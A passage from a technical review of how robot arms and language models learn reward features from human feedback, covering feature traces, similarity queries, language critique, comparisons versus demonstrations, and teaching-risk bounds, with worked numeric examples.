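| Feedback | Rewrites that were valid | Questions it then solved |
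|---|---|---|
| The solution is incorrect | 2.09% | 7.05% |
| The solution is incorrect, and here is the right answer | 1.98% | 6.88% |
| A step-by-step criticism written by a model | 36.47% | 55.37% |

Even the right answer helped the model little unless the feedback also showed where its reasoning had gone wrong. Training with step-by-step criticism raised the model's average score on eight reasoning tests to 47.1%, compared with 42.7% for the better of two methods that used only rewards.

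These results support the claim that words are informative, but they are weaker evidence that words reveal missing concepts. Zhang and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B criticise its own work, which raised its average score to 68.1%, compared with 64.5% for the better reward-only method. A model's own criticism can't mention a concept the model lacks, so that gain must have come from better use of what it already knew.

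Learning to predict criticism is a more promising way to acquire a concept. To predict when a critic will object, a model has to represent whatever leads to the objection. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* proves that, early in training, predicting criticism can change more aspects of an idealised learner's internal representation than the few that its rare successes provide information about. The criticism has to be varied enough to cover those other aspects.

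A robot arm that learns to predict "you're too close to me" could acquire the concept of distance to the person or, as with comparisons, only a stand-in for it. But the experiments measured how well the small model did its tasks, not whether it had acquired a new concept.

### "Be careful with fragile things"

The language-model methods all depend on the learner understanding the criticism. Cheng and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent must already have some common sense and be able to reason in ordinary language before it can learn from language feedback. A robot arm must also connect the words to quantities it can compute, which researchers call grounding. If it can't, a remark may identify the missing concept without enabling the arm to learn it.

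Suppose the person says "be careful with fragile things", and the arm can carry the cup past either a wine glass or a cushion. The arm could add a new feature:

closeness to fragile things = Σ fragile(object) × closeness(object)

The sum runs over the objects on the table, and the weight on this feature should be negative. In this made-up example, closeness is 1 for the object the route passes and 0 for the other. But the arm still needs a way to work out fragile(object), which is 1 for a fragile object and 0 for any other.

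| What the arm counts as fragile | Glass | Cushion | Feature on the route past the glass | Feature on the route past the cushion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it has no measure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anything shiny | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anything that breaks easily | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the feature has the same value on both routes, so no weight on it will help. The arm now has a name for the concept but behaves as it did before. Counting shiny things works here, but it would make the arm avoid a steel bowl and knock over a dull clay pot.

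"Careful" is also ambiguous. It might mean keeping a greater distance, moving more slowly or gripping more gently. The cup may be fragile too, and the arm can't keep its distance from a cup it is holding. Hirota and colleagues give a similar example, "Be careful around that stove", and leave such remarks to future work.

The objection is weaker for "keep it away from me", because the arm only has to locate the speaker and measure a distance. A remark therefore helps more when its words describe something close to what the arm can already measure.

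### Borrowing meaning from pretrained models

Defenders of language can reply that a robot arm no longer has to learn what words mean from scratch. In *InterPreT*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a robot system that learns predicates, which are yes-or-no concepts such as "the cup is on the plate", starting with none. If the robot proposes to pick up a coaster, a person may explain that the coaster is too large to grasp. GPT-4 then infers that the robot needs a predicate for "small enough to grasp" and writes a short program to compute it.

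The program can use the position, size and category of each object that the robot's vision software detects. GPT-4 revises the program if its output conflicts with what the person says later. In one example, the program for "on" required the upper block to lie within the edges of the lower one. After the person's feedback showed this was wrong, GPT-4 changed the program to accept blocks that only partly overlapped.

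In this system, language added concepts to the robot's list. In simulated kitchens, the robot learned what it needed from 17 to 55 pieces of feedback per training run. Han and colleagues note that earlier methods, which learned predicates from labelled examples, needed at least 500 to 1,000 labels per predicate.

The new concepts also helped in unfamiliar situations. On the hardest simulated tasks, which combined new objects with new goals, the robot succeeded 73% of the time. A system in which a language model wrote similar programs without human feedback succeeded 38% of the time. Another language model, which planned from a plain list of objects and positions, solved none of these tasks. It solved 34% when the researchers added descriptions based on the learned predicates.

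The method was less reliable when the robot had to learn many concepts at once. In the table-setting tasks, the robot succeeded in 37% of the hardest cases when it started from nothing, but in all of them when it started with predicates from a simpler kitchen. With a real robot and a person typing the feedback, success on the hardest tasks fell to 40%, partly because the arm often failed to carry out the plans.

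GPT-4 presumably had the concept "too large to grasp" before the person mentioned it, though researchers can test whether a pretrained model already represents a given concept. The robot's planner lacked the concept, and the person's remark prompted GPT-4 to supply it. This may be enough for a robot arm in a kitchen, which needs a working measure regardless of where it comes from.

The same approach could handle part of the request about fragile things. Vision software might label an object "wine glass", and a language model could write a program that treats wine glasses as fragile. But a program that uses only position, size and category can't distinguish crystal from plastic. Even if the person points out its mistakes, GPT-4 can't fix them using measurements the robot doesn't take. If the person says "be careful when the coffee is hot", an arm without a temperature sensor will need a substitute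 for temperature, such as how recently someone filled the cup.

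## The view that people should be asked about the concept itself

The arm could ask the person to teach it the concept instead of waiting for a remark that its software can translate. People who demonstrate a task or push the arm are trying to get the task done properly, so their feedback mixes what matters (the features) with how much it matters (the weights). Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, argue that a robot should learn the two separately. People first teach it the features through input meant only for that. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations, corrections or other ordinary feedback.

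In their example, someone shows a robot how to keep a cup away from a laptop. After one demonstration, the robot might conclude that the person likes curved paths or an upright cup. If it already had the concept of distance to the laptop, it could work out what the person wanted much more quickly.

Bobu and colleagues teach the arm a feature by asking people to put its positions in order. They reject the most obvious method, which is to give each of many positions a number, because the arm would need too many numbers and people are unreliable at expressing their preferences that precisely.

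### Feature traces

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, the first version of this method, Bobu and colleagues have the arm ask for lessons when a low estimate of β shows that it can't explain a push. Each lesson is a feature trace, a sequence of states along which the person makes one feature steadily decrease. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person holds the arm over the middle of the laptop and moves it outwards until it is far enough away. They repeat this from different heights and in different directions so that the arm doesn't learn one direction of movement instead of the concept.

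In a trace of n + 1 states, every earlier state should have more of the feature than every later one, which gives n(n + 1)/2 ordered pairs. The traces in one of the experiments averaged 39 states, and a trace of that length gives 741 pairs. A person who moves the arm only ten times can therefore provide 7,410 pairs.

A small neural network then learns a function φ that assigns each state a value between 0 and 1. The method assumes that the probability of the person placing state s above state s′ is

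P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

This is the noisily rational model with a feature in place of the reward. It allows for some mistakes, such as a hand briefly drifting back towards the laptop. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the recorded order.

The ordered pairs don't make values comparable across traces. The network's values could fall from 0.9 to 0.5 along one trace and from 0.4 to 0 along another, even though both start right above the laptop. The method therefore adds pairs of starting states and pairs of final states, each with a target probability of 0.5, which pushes their values together. Ten traces provide 45 pairs of starts and 45 pairs of ends, bringing the total to 7,500 training pairs. If someone can't start where the feature is strongest or finish where it is absent, they can rate the two ends of the trace from 0 to 10.

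The arm then uses the original push to set the new feature's weight, which starts at zero. Suppose the push reduced the total closeness to the laptop from 4 to 1, and the step size α is 0.1. By the usual update rule, the new weight is 0 + 0.1 × (1 − 4), or −0.3. The arm updates only this weight, because the push changed the new feature most, and then replans its path.

Traces also cover situations that demonstrations leave out. Nobody demonstrating the task well would hold coffee over the keyboard, but a trace starts there. A trace also ranks all the states along its path, whereas a demonstration only suggests that the path as a whole was good.

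### Teaching features to a real and a simulated arm

Bobu and colleagues first had someone familiar with the method teach a real robot arm six features. These included the height above the table, the tilt of the cup, closeness to a laptop, and closeness to a person, which counted more in front of the person than at their side. The researchers tested each learned feature on 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. The errors were much smaller than those of an untrained network and generally shrank with more traces. The arm learned only the rough shape of the hardest feature, which discouraged hitting either of two objects or passing between them.

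When the network received both positions and orientations, it picked up accidental correlations between them, so the researchers trained each feature on only one of the two. To choose which one, they had to know whether the concept was about where the cup was or how it was tilted. The arm therefore did not learn the concept entirely from the traces.

They then compared the method with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a reward from demonstrations and raw measurements. In each of three tasks, the arm had two features and lacked a third that mattered. The competing network received the same two features, and its demonstrations averaged 61 states, compared with 39 for the traces. Feature traces led to a more accurate reward at every amount of data. The network did not steadily improve with more demonstrations, up to the maximum of ten, though Bobu and colleagues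 accept that it might have with many more.

The arm also planned better paths with the trace-based rewards, but this advantage was less clear. The choice of method accounted for about 36% of the variation in reward error not explained by other factors in the analysis (partial η², calculated from F(1,595) = 335.5), but only about 2% of the corresponding variation in path quality (from F(1,596) = 15.0).

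Next, 12 people who had never used the method taught three features to a simulated arm, giving ten traces per feature. Because of the pandemic, they had to drag the arm around a screen with a cursor. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's, and the difference from the expert's was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). Rewards built on these features were still more accurate than those the competing network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot.

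All 12 people had a technical background. More importantly, the researchers told them which feature to teach and showed them a picture of it. Bobu and colleagues say they still need to test whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, as someone would after pushing the arm away on instinct. The study therefore supports using traces to acquire a concept that someone has already identified.

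The 2022 paper also has people teach every feature from scratch before they teach the reward. The method beat deep inverse reinforcement learning most of the time, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

### Which two runs are most alike?

Someone may care about a concept without being able to isolate it well enough to give a trace. In *SIRL*, Bobu and colleagues therefore use similarity queries, in which the person watches three runs and picks the two most alike. Two runs can follow very different paths and still seem alike if, for example, both keep the cup low and far from the laptop.

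A neural network turns each run into an embedding. The distance d between two runs is the squared distance between their embeddings. If the person says that runs A and B are alike and C is the odd one out, the network's loss is

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0) + max(d(A, B) − d(B, C) + α, 0)

This is called a triplet loss, and α is now a margin. The loss is zero only when A and B are closer to each other than either is to C, by at least that margin.

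In a made-up example, path A goes around the left of the table and path B around the right, both far from the person. Path C looks almost the same as A but passes the person's chest. The embedding is a single number, and α is 1.

| | A | B | C | d(A, B) | d(A, C) | d(B, C) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| After training | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

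Before training, the network groups the runs by the shape of their paths. After training, it groups them by something that could be distance from the person. Nobody has said whether that distance is good or bad, so the same embedding can work for people with different preferences. The arm then learns those preferences from pairwise comparisons.

Bobu and colleagues tested this on a small grid and a robot arm, using simulated people who cared about four features. Each run of the arm consisted of 2,037 numbers. They trained the embeddings on 100 to 1,000 similarity queries, then used up to 190 comparisons to learn each new preference. On the grid, similarity queries beat every alternative. With the arm, training on 100 queries worked no better than using a random network, but with more queries the method overtook the others.

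The researchers also trained embeddings on the same number of pairwise comparisons, either all from one simulated person or divided among 10 or 50. These embeddings were often less useful than random ones, which come from an untrained network. A random network scrambles the information about a run but doesn't favour any part of it. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on comparisons had learned stand-ins for what people cared about, which made new preferences harder to learn than they would have been from scratch.

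The benefit was smaller with real people. Ten participants, most with a technical background, each answered 100 similarity queries about a simulated arm. The task involved only two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. The resulting embedding predicted these features about twice as well as a random embedding. It also led to more accurate predictions of people's choices (p = 0.025), including for people whose similarity answers were left out of training (p = 0.043).

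Some participants said a run looked different depending on the camera angle. Others struggled when one pair of runs matched in height but another pair matched in distance from the laptop. As in the study of feature traces, the researchers had explained the relevant features beforehand. They say this almost "engineered" the participants' idea of the task.

Similarity queries also leave the concept unnamed. The arm may learn to compute something useful, but neither the arm nor its owner can easily check what it is computing.

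### Which feature decided the choice?

A more direct approach is to ask people why they prefer one option to another. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways of driving a simulated car. They asked which one people preferred and which of seven features, including speed and distance to other cars, was most responsible for the difference.

The method assumes that people usually name the feature that contributed most to the difference in reward:

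P(naming feature i) ∝ exp(β × size of wᵢ × size of the difference in Φᵢ)

In the kitchen, suppose two routes differ by 1 in height and by 2 in laptop intrusion. The height weight has size 1, the laptop weight is equally likely to have size 0.1 or 1, and β is 1. The probability that the person says the laptop decided their choice is 0.31 under the smaller laptop weight and 0.73 under the larger one. If the person gives that answer, the probability the arm assigns to the larger weight rises from 0.5 to 0.70, in addition to whatever the arm learns from the choice itself.

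Ten people answered 20 questions of each type, with and without the question about features. When they then compared the driving styles the car had learned, they picked the one learned with feature questions 74% of the time. These participants, unlike those who taught the robot arms, were expressing their own preferences.

In a small pilot study, people also chose more consistently when comparisons came with the feature question. The estimate of β was 5.65, compared with 1.6 for comparisons alone. If one option is better by 0.5, the model predicts that people will pick it 94% of the time with the higher value and 69% with the lower one. The question may have made people think harder, but the system had also chosen easier pairs, which differed in only a few features.

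People could only choose from the car's list of features, which may leave out their real reason. If an arm listed only effort, height and the laptop, someone who picked the route behind the laptop to protect their chest would have to name one of those, and the arm would learn the wrong reason. Basu and colleagues let people answer "I don't know", which helped in simulation, but they modelled this answer as meaning that the listed features mattered about equally. To find missing concepts, the arm would need a separate answer, "none of these".

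*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also draws conclusions from what people leave out. Participants chose between mushrooms that differed in six features, such as colour, weight and smell. Some also judged individual features and described which ones had mattered. If someone mentioned only colour, the system assumed that the other differences didn't affect that choice. It could then swap the weights of the two mushrooms, keep the person's answer, and treat the result as a new comparison. With five features unmentioned, one answer can produce up to 31 extra comparisons.

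The system swaps only values that appear in the pair. This is cautious, because people may not mention a feature simply because both options were acceptable in that respect. A person choosing between two routes that both avoid the laptop has no reason to mention it, so their silence doesn't mean the arm is allowed to pass over it.

In simulations, this method needed fewer examples than comparisons alone to learn accurate rewards, especially when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better in a flight-booking task with real people's descriptions, which GPT-4 matched to a list of eight features. Peng and colleagues then tested 36 people on the mushroom task, 12 for each type of question. The learned rewards were again more accurate, though the researchers had given participants the preferences to follow.

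*Masked IRL* (2025) describes a related method that doesn't need the extra question. A language model reads an instruction alongside a demonstration and marks which measurements are relevant. Training then discourages the reward from depending on the others. Like the mushroom system, this method selects from what the agent can already measure.

### Naming what two of three have in common

To find a concept that nobody has listed, the agent has to let people name it. In *Crowdsourcing Feature Discovery via Adaptively Chosen Comparisons*, Zou, Chaudhuri and Kalai (2015) showed online workers three images or silent video clips and asked them to name something that two shared and the third lacked.

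The comparison matters because people describing one thing at a time often mention details that don't distinguish it from the others. When ten workers described ten clips of a man using sign language, they produced 33 labels about things such as his hair, his clothes and his gesturing. Every label fitted all ten clips equally well.

Random groups of three also produce repetitive answers. With the sign-language clips, 60% of the answers were about whether the man used one hand or two. Zou and colleagues therefore had other workers label the whole collection for each new feature, and the system stopped showing any group that a labeled feature already divided two against one. Once the clips were labeled as one-handed or two-handed, for instance, it no longer showed two one-handed signs with a two-handed one.

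The methods were compared by how many useful features each found with 35 questions. To count, a feature had to divide the collection meaningfully and differ from the others on at least 10% of the items.

| Method | Sign-language clips | Faces | Ties, tiles and flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threes chosen using earlier answers | 24.5 | 25.3 | 19 |
| Random threes | 12.5 | 18.7 | 14 |
| Pairs chosen using earlier answers | 11.5 | 14.5 | 10.5 |
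| One item at a time | 9 | 13 | 12 |

Pairs did poorly because a few features were enough to tell every pair apart, which left the system with nothing to ask.

Zou and colleagues calculated how much the choice of questions can matter. If M independent features are each present in half of an unlimited collection, a given feature divides a random group of three in the required way with probability 3 × (1/2)² × (1/2), or 3/8. A system that uses earlier answers to choose its questions needs at most M ÷ 3/8 questions on average. A system that doesn't needs at least (8/5)^(M − 1), because obvious features keep hiding the last one. For 20 features, the totals are about 53 and more than 7,500. These figures exclude the work of labelling the collection.

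An engineer could apply the same idea to videos of a robot arm. Someone might say that two of three runs "go behind me", which would give the arm a name for the concept and a first few labelled examples. But people name what they notice, whether or not they care about it, so the arm would still need ordinary feedback to learn that passing behind someone matters and the colour of the cup doesn't.

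### The extra effort

All these methods require people to do something besides the task. For example, someone who has just kept coffee from spilling on their laptop may not want to give ten lessons about laptops.

The studies that measured effort found little extra burden. In Peng and colleagues' study, people who described the important features were not significantly slower or more frustrated than those who only made comparisons. People who gave feature preferences without descriptions took longer and were more frustrated. But with 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

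In the study by Merker and colleagues, people rated their workload at 25.6 on a standard scale when an arm named the feature it was unsure about, 28.1 when they got no guidance, and 28.3 when they first watched the arm's own attempt. These differences were not significant. Five of the 12 people preferred the arm to name the feature, five preferred to watch its attempt, and two preferred no guidance. One of those two said that knowing what the arm was confused about made them "think a bit more".

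Watching the attempt worked less well than the question, though, because people who had only seen the arm's path often misjudged which feature it was having trouble with. This supports asking about the concept directly, at least for features that the arm already has.

The system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* saves effort in another way, by taking the concept from a remark and using demonstrations only to learn the weights. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model checks whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes code to compute it. It can also broaden and remove features, to fix the other two defects described earlier.

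The researchers tested the system on a simulated grid, scoring paths from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). When the feature set needed all three kinds of edit, the system scored 0.99, compared with 0.69 for a method that could only add features. When the only problem was a missing feature, both scored 1.00, so adding features was enough. The other two kinds of edit helped when a feature was too narrow or the list had become cluttered.

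Twelve people then saw a simulated arm's path next to the target path and typed corrections. They rated the system significantly better at understanding their intent than either of two alternatives, but not significantly easier to use.

The system treats remarks as information about features only, but a remark, like a push, can convey both what matters and how much it matters. If someone says "Stay even further away from the laptop", the system ignores what they are saying about the feature's weight.

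### Comfort and other abstract concepts

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts, such as comfort, may be too abstract for people to teach with feature traces. Someone may feel uneasy because the arm is close, fast, or approaching from behind. To give a trace, they would have to find a path along which their discomfort steadily fades. The network would also need the arm's speed as an input, but in these experiments it received only positions or orientations.

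Language doesn't fully solve this either. The paper on language-guided editing says that some tasks may involve features that are hard to put into words, and that its language model handles common preferences well but not personal or surprising ones. If someone feels comfortable only when they can see the arm's elbow, the model is unlikely to infer that from "you're making me nervous".

Similarity queries work better for comfort, because people can judge that two runs felt alike without explaining why. But the answers are less reliable when several things change at once, as they would in most runs that differ in comfort. Bobu and colleagues suggest building the embedding in stages and using each version to choose clearer questions. An arm that had already learned about distance could then show three runs that pass equally close to the person but differ in speed.

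### When several features change at once

Feature traces can be ambiguous too. As described earlier, Ngui and colleagues address this by letting people move the objects instead of the arm.

Some concepts apply only under certain conditions. For example, a robot arm might need to avoid a laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one. The network from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* receives no information about whether the cup is open, so it learned the same feature for both cases. Ngui and colleagues gave other networks that information and added "no preference" traces, in which the arm carries a closed cup and the feature should stay constant throughout. Two of the networks then made almost no errors with the closed cup.

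Ngui and colleagues recorded these traces in extended reality, where people can hold a virtual cup over a virtual laptop without damaging anything. This removes a drawback of feature traces, which require people to put the arm where they don't want it. But someone still has to realise that the lid matters and provide the traces with the closed cup.

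## Does feedback that settles weights also expose missing concepts?

Teaching an arm a concept takes extra effort, which people could save if their ordinary feedback already revealed that the concept was missing. Most proofs about feedback assume that the agent has the right features and establish how quickly people can teach it the weights, so they don't directly address whether feedback exposes missing features.

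### How far feedback narrows the weights

Larian and colleagues measure reward ambiguity, the size of the set of reward weights still consistent with the feedback. They assume the person giving feedback never makes mistakes and limit the weight vector to a length of at most one. With two features, the possible weights fill a disk. If someone prefers a run that has more of the first feature and is otherwise the same, the first weight can't be negative, which leaves half the disk. A similar answer about the second feature leaves a quarter of it.

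They compared four kinds of feedback in a small grid world with two features. The order depended on how much feedback there was.

| Ambiguity left | Five pieces of feedback | Unlimited feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Least | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
| | Comparisons | Corrections |
| | Corrections | Demonstrations |
| Most | Stops | Stops |

Demonstrations do well early on because each one implies many judgements. Every action the person passed up along the way adds a condition on w, whereas a comparison adds only one. When Larian and colleagues varied the amount of feedback from one piece to 20, demonstrations always left the least ambiguity, though comparisons had nearly caught up by 15. Corrections and stops levelled off much sooner, because new ones mostly repeated what earlier ones had established.

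With unlimited feedback, comparisons provably leave less ambiguity than demonstrations, corrections or stops. Each of those three implies that one trajectory is at least as good as another, and a person could make the same judgement in a comparison. Comparisons can also rank the second-best route against the third, which a demonstration of the best route doesn't do, and they can rank runs that start in different places, which a correction never does. The proof assumes that some of these extra judgements add new information, which might not be true in a very simple environment.

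When a person stops the arm, they choose to have it stand still rather than continue along its path, so the stop provides no information about features that are absent from that path. If the arm moves along the edge of the table, where laptop intrusion is always zero, it learns nothing about the weight on laptop intrusion, however many times the person stops it.

Even unlimited comparisons may not settle the weights if they all come from one environment. Suppose the table is so narrow that every route has a laptop intrusion of 2. The laptop then changes every route's reward by the same amount, so weights of −0.1, −1 and even +1 predict the same choices. On a wider table, an arm with a weight of +1 would steer toward the laptop. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that if a second environment allows differences in features that the first does not, some wrong weights fit all possible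 feedback from the first environment but not from the second.

Feedback from the wider table would fix this fault because the arm can already measure the distance to the laptop, even though the fault would look like a missing concept to someone watching. An arm that can't measure the distance to a person still couldn't do so after collecting feedback in a hundred kitchens, although that feedback might stop making sense.

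### How quickly criticism can lead to the answer

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar theory for feedback in words. The learner tries something and reads a comment on it, but never sees a score. It has a set of hypotheses, each a text that describes the task in enough detail to determine the reward for any attempt, and it can check whether a hypothesis is consistent with a comment.

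The "transfer eluder dimension" measures how hard such a task is. It is the length of the longest series of attempts in which, before each attempt, two hypotheses fit all the comments so far but predict different rewards for that attempt (the full definition allows for small errors). If the dimension is low, a few comments settle a lot about the rewards of later attempts.

The paper's main example is a problem with L reasoning steps and n options at each, where only a completely correct solution earns a reward. With ten options and five steps, it resembles a combination lock with five dials. The table leaves out constant factors.

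| Feedback on each attempt | Upper limit on the dimension | Ten options, five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | n to the power L | 100,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | n × L | 50 |
| Where the first mistake is, and the right step | L | 5 |
| All the right steps | Constant | 1 |

Someone guessing the code to a combination lock who hears only "right" or "wrong" may have to try almost every combination. If they hear which dial is the first wrong one, they can solve the dials one at a time, with at most ten tries each. If they also hear the right digit, they need only one try per dial. In this sense, learning from language feedback can be exponentially faster than learning from a reward.

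The speed comes from the information in the feedback, whether or not it is given in words. "That's wrong" helps no more than a score, and a push that corrected the first mistake would help as much as a sentence that corrected it. A full demonstration works best here because the problem has one right answer. In a kitchen, a demonstration of one good route doesn't show the robot arm what to do after someone moves the laptop.

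Xu and colleagues also prove that if feedback distinguishes between hypotheses at least as well as rewards would, it is no harder to learn from than rewards, by their measure. But a task can score high on this measure and still be easy. For example, if the feedback states the best action, the learner can take it without finding out what the other actions were worth.

### What both theories assume

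Both theories assume that the agent can already represent the truth. Larian and colleagues give the agent its features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Xu and colleagues assume that the true hypothesis is among those the learner can consider.

Xu and colleagues checked something close to this assumption when they tested their learning method, HELiX, on the game Battleship. A language model proposed several hypotheses at each turn, and HELiX chose its next move by scoring the possible moves under each one. It did better than the same model reasoning its way to a single move, though it used about four times as many tokens. The researchers checked ten games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the candidates at about 96% of the steps. However, the answer in Battleship is always an arrangement of ships on a grid, whereas nobody can list in advance everything a person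 might want from a robot arm carrying coffee.

If the learner can't represent the truth, both theories' measures of progress can mislead. Reward ambiguity is zero when the feedback has settled the weights, but also when the feedback contradicts every possible set of weights. In the theoretical version of HELiX, the learner keeps the hypotheses that fit nearly as well as its best one, so a false hypothesis can survive because the others fit worse. An engineer could catch both problems by checking how well the best available explanation fits the feedback.

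### Four paths and a hidden reason

A made-up example shows what changes when a concept is missing. Its conclusions come from working through the algebra, not from any of the papers above. An arm can take four paths from the same starting point, and it can compute two features.

| Path | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 |
| d | −1 | −1 |

The person likes path a best because it is the only one that keeps its distance from their chest, and the arm can't measure that distance. The weights w₁ and w₂ can be positive or negative, but they can't both be zero, since every path would then get the same score.

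Suppose the person makes no mistakes and demonstrates path a. If they could have chosen any of the four paths, a must be at least as good as b (w₁ ≤ 0), as c (w₂ ≤ 0) and as d (w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0). Only zero weights meet all three conditions, so a single demonstration is enough to show that a concept is missing.

With comparisons, the person has to pick a over each of the other three paths. Any two of those answers have an explanation:

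| The person picks | Weights that explain it | Path the arm then prefers |
|---|---|---|
| a over b and a over c | (−1, −1) | d |
| a over b and a over d | (−1, 2) | c |
| a over c and a over d | (2, −1) | b |

In each row, the arm's top-ranked path is the one that the person hasn't yet compared with a, whichever non-zero weights the arm uses to fit the two answers. If the arm shows the person that path and asks about it, the answer will therefore complete the contradiction.

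If the person corrects the arm from b to a, and the arm reads this as a choice between those two paths, weights of (−1, 0) explain it. Some weights will always explain a single choice between two paths with different features. For example, setting w to the chosen path's features minus the rejected path's gives the chosen path the higher reward. So one such choice can't reveal a missing concept by itself. The test for wasted effort in a push avoids this limit because it uses more information than the choice. With choices alone, an arm that acts on what it has learned will move on to d, and then to c if the person corrects it again. After a third correction, no weights fit all three choices.

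The demonstration worked faster because the arm assumed that the person had considered all four paths. That assumption can cause a false alarm, just as the simplified pictures of a task described earlier can. Someone with weights of (−1, −1) and no hidden reason may demonstrate path a because they overlooked path d. A comparison avoids this because the person sees both options.

Path a is also a special case, because no weights can make it the single best path. With the features plotted as coordinates, a lies inside the triangle formed by b, c and d, and a weighted sum is always highest at a corner. If the hidden reason had favoured b instead, the arm could have fitted that choice with weights of (1, 0), which make b the best path. It would then have learned a false preference for the first feature, which correlates with the hidden reason, without detecting the missing concept.

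Comparisons might still reveal that gap. If the person likes b best and a least, they will pick b, c and d over a, and no weights fit all three answers. A demonstration of b doesn't show how they rank a, c and d. Comparisons can reproduce every judgement that the other kinds of feedback imply, so with unlimited comparisons and no mistakes, they will expose any gap that the others would. In this respect, the result of Larian and colleagues also holds for missing concepts.

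But even a complete set of comparisons may not expose a missing concept. If the person ranks the paths b, c, a, d, weights of (2, 1) reproduce the whole ranking. The arm then settles on a narrow range of weights without learning why the person made those choices, and it may choose badly when the person moves their chair.

### When people make mistakes

Real people slip, so one odd demonstration may mean nothing. In the noisily rational model, a demonstration of path a has a probability of

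1 / (1 + exp(w₁) + exp(w₂) + exp(−w₁ − w₂))

with β included in the weights. The three exponentials multiply to one, so their sum is at least three. The probability is therefore never more than 1/4, which is what someone choosing at random would produce. It would take five demonstrations of a in a row to bring the probability down to 1/1024.

By a similar calculation, no weights give the three contradictory comparisons a probability above 1/8. Each demonstration of a therefore provides as much evidence as two coin flips, and each comparison as much as one, so demonstrations are still more efficient in this example, but only by a factor of two.

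### Pairs that look equal to the arm

A better comparison might use two paths with the same known features. Suppose path e has features (0, 0), like a, but passes right in front of the person. Whatever the weights, the arm predicts that the person will be indifferent between a and e. If the person makes no mistakes and says that a is clearly better, that one answer shows that the arm is missing a feature.

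If the person's answers are noisy, the arm can show them the same pair repeatedly. Ten answers would all match by chance with a probability of 2/1024, or about 0.2%, since they could all favour either path. The two paths' known rewards don't have to be equal. If they differ by 0.1 and β is 1, the probability rises only to about 0.22%.

These calculations treat each answer as an independent coin flip, but people remember what they said last time, and some tend to pick whichever video is on the left. It would be safer to swap the videos' positions and use several different pairs. The arm can build the pairs itself, because it only has to match features it can compute. It can't tell which pairs will differ in the concept it lacks, so some of its questions will reveal nothing.

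An arm that chooses its questions to learn about weights would have no reason to ask about pairs it considers equal. As in the earlier example of twenty identical picks, the answers can't change its belief about w. The arm in the follow-up study by Merker and colleagues, for example, picks the comparisons it expects to learn most from, given its fixed features. To find missing concepts as well, an arm would have to set aside some questions for pairs it considers equal.

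A consistent preference for a over e would show only that a concept is missing, not which one, as would a push that the arm's existing concepts can't account for.

### How much harm a gap can do

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla's teaching risk, written ρ, gives a limit on the damage. Haug and colleagues consider a learner that imitates a teacher as well as it can on the features it has. They prove that the difference between the two in true reward is less than

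ε / σ + ρ × D

Here ε is how far the learner is from matching the teacher on the features it can compute. D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two behaviours, including the features the learner lacks. The number σ corrects for distortion in how the learner sees its features, and is 1 if some features are simply absent.

More demonstrations can reduce ε, but they don't change ρ. In the earlier example, an arm with no measure of the person had a teaching risk of 0.5. Even if that arm matches its three known features perfectly, the formula still allows a loss of up to half of D.

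This is a worst case, and the actual loss is often much smaller. In simulated grids of 400 cells, Haug and colleagues found that many learners performed well despite a high teaching risk, especially when distant rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones. Learners in that setting had time to reach a good cell and only needed to know where one was.

Haug and colleagues also put a limit on how visible the gap can be. They show that there are always some weights on the learner's features under which the truly best behaviour falls short of the apparent best by no more than

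D × ρ / √(1 − ρ²)

in the case where features are simply absent. With a teaching risk of 0.5, this is about 0.58 × D, and with a risk of 0.1 it is about 0.10 × D. A small gap therefore does little harm and leaves little evidence.

A large gap can also leave little evidence, because this formula gives only a maximum. Haug and colleagues also show that the truly best behaviour always looks at least slightly wrong to a learner with a teaching risk above zero, but only when the set of achievable behaviours has a smooth edge. The four paths form a shape with corners, so a demonstration of path b can look perfect to the arm.

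A teacher who knows about the gap can sometimes reduce the harm by demonstrating imperfect behavior. In the row of five cells described earlier, the perfect teacher earns an average reward of 0.75, but the learner may end up at the opposite end with an average of −0.75. If the teacher instead moves between the middle cell and the one to its right, the teacher's average is only 0.25, but the learner's worst result improves to −0.25.

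The more lasting remedy is to teach the learner a new feature. Haug and colleagues tested a teacher that repeatedly adds whichever available feature reduces ρ the most. It clearly beat adding features at random and did almost as well as a teacher that simulated the learner's response to every option. But it needed the true weights and a list of the features the learner lacked. At the kitchen table, the person may not know what the arm can measure, and the arm hasn't learned what the person cares about.

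### Experiments that compare several kinds of feedback

Experiments might settle what the proofs leave open, but most experiments that compare kinds of feedback measure how well the agent does its task. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran one of the broadest of these experiments in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They simulated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. For each kind, they trained a neural network to predict rewards, then trained an agent on the predicted rewards.

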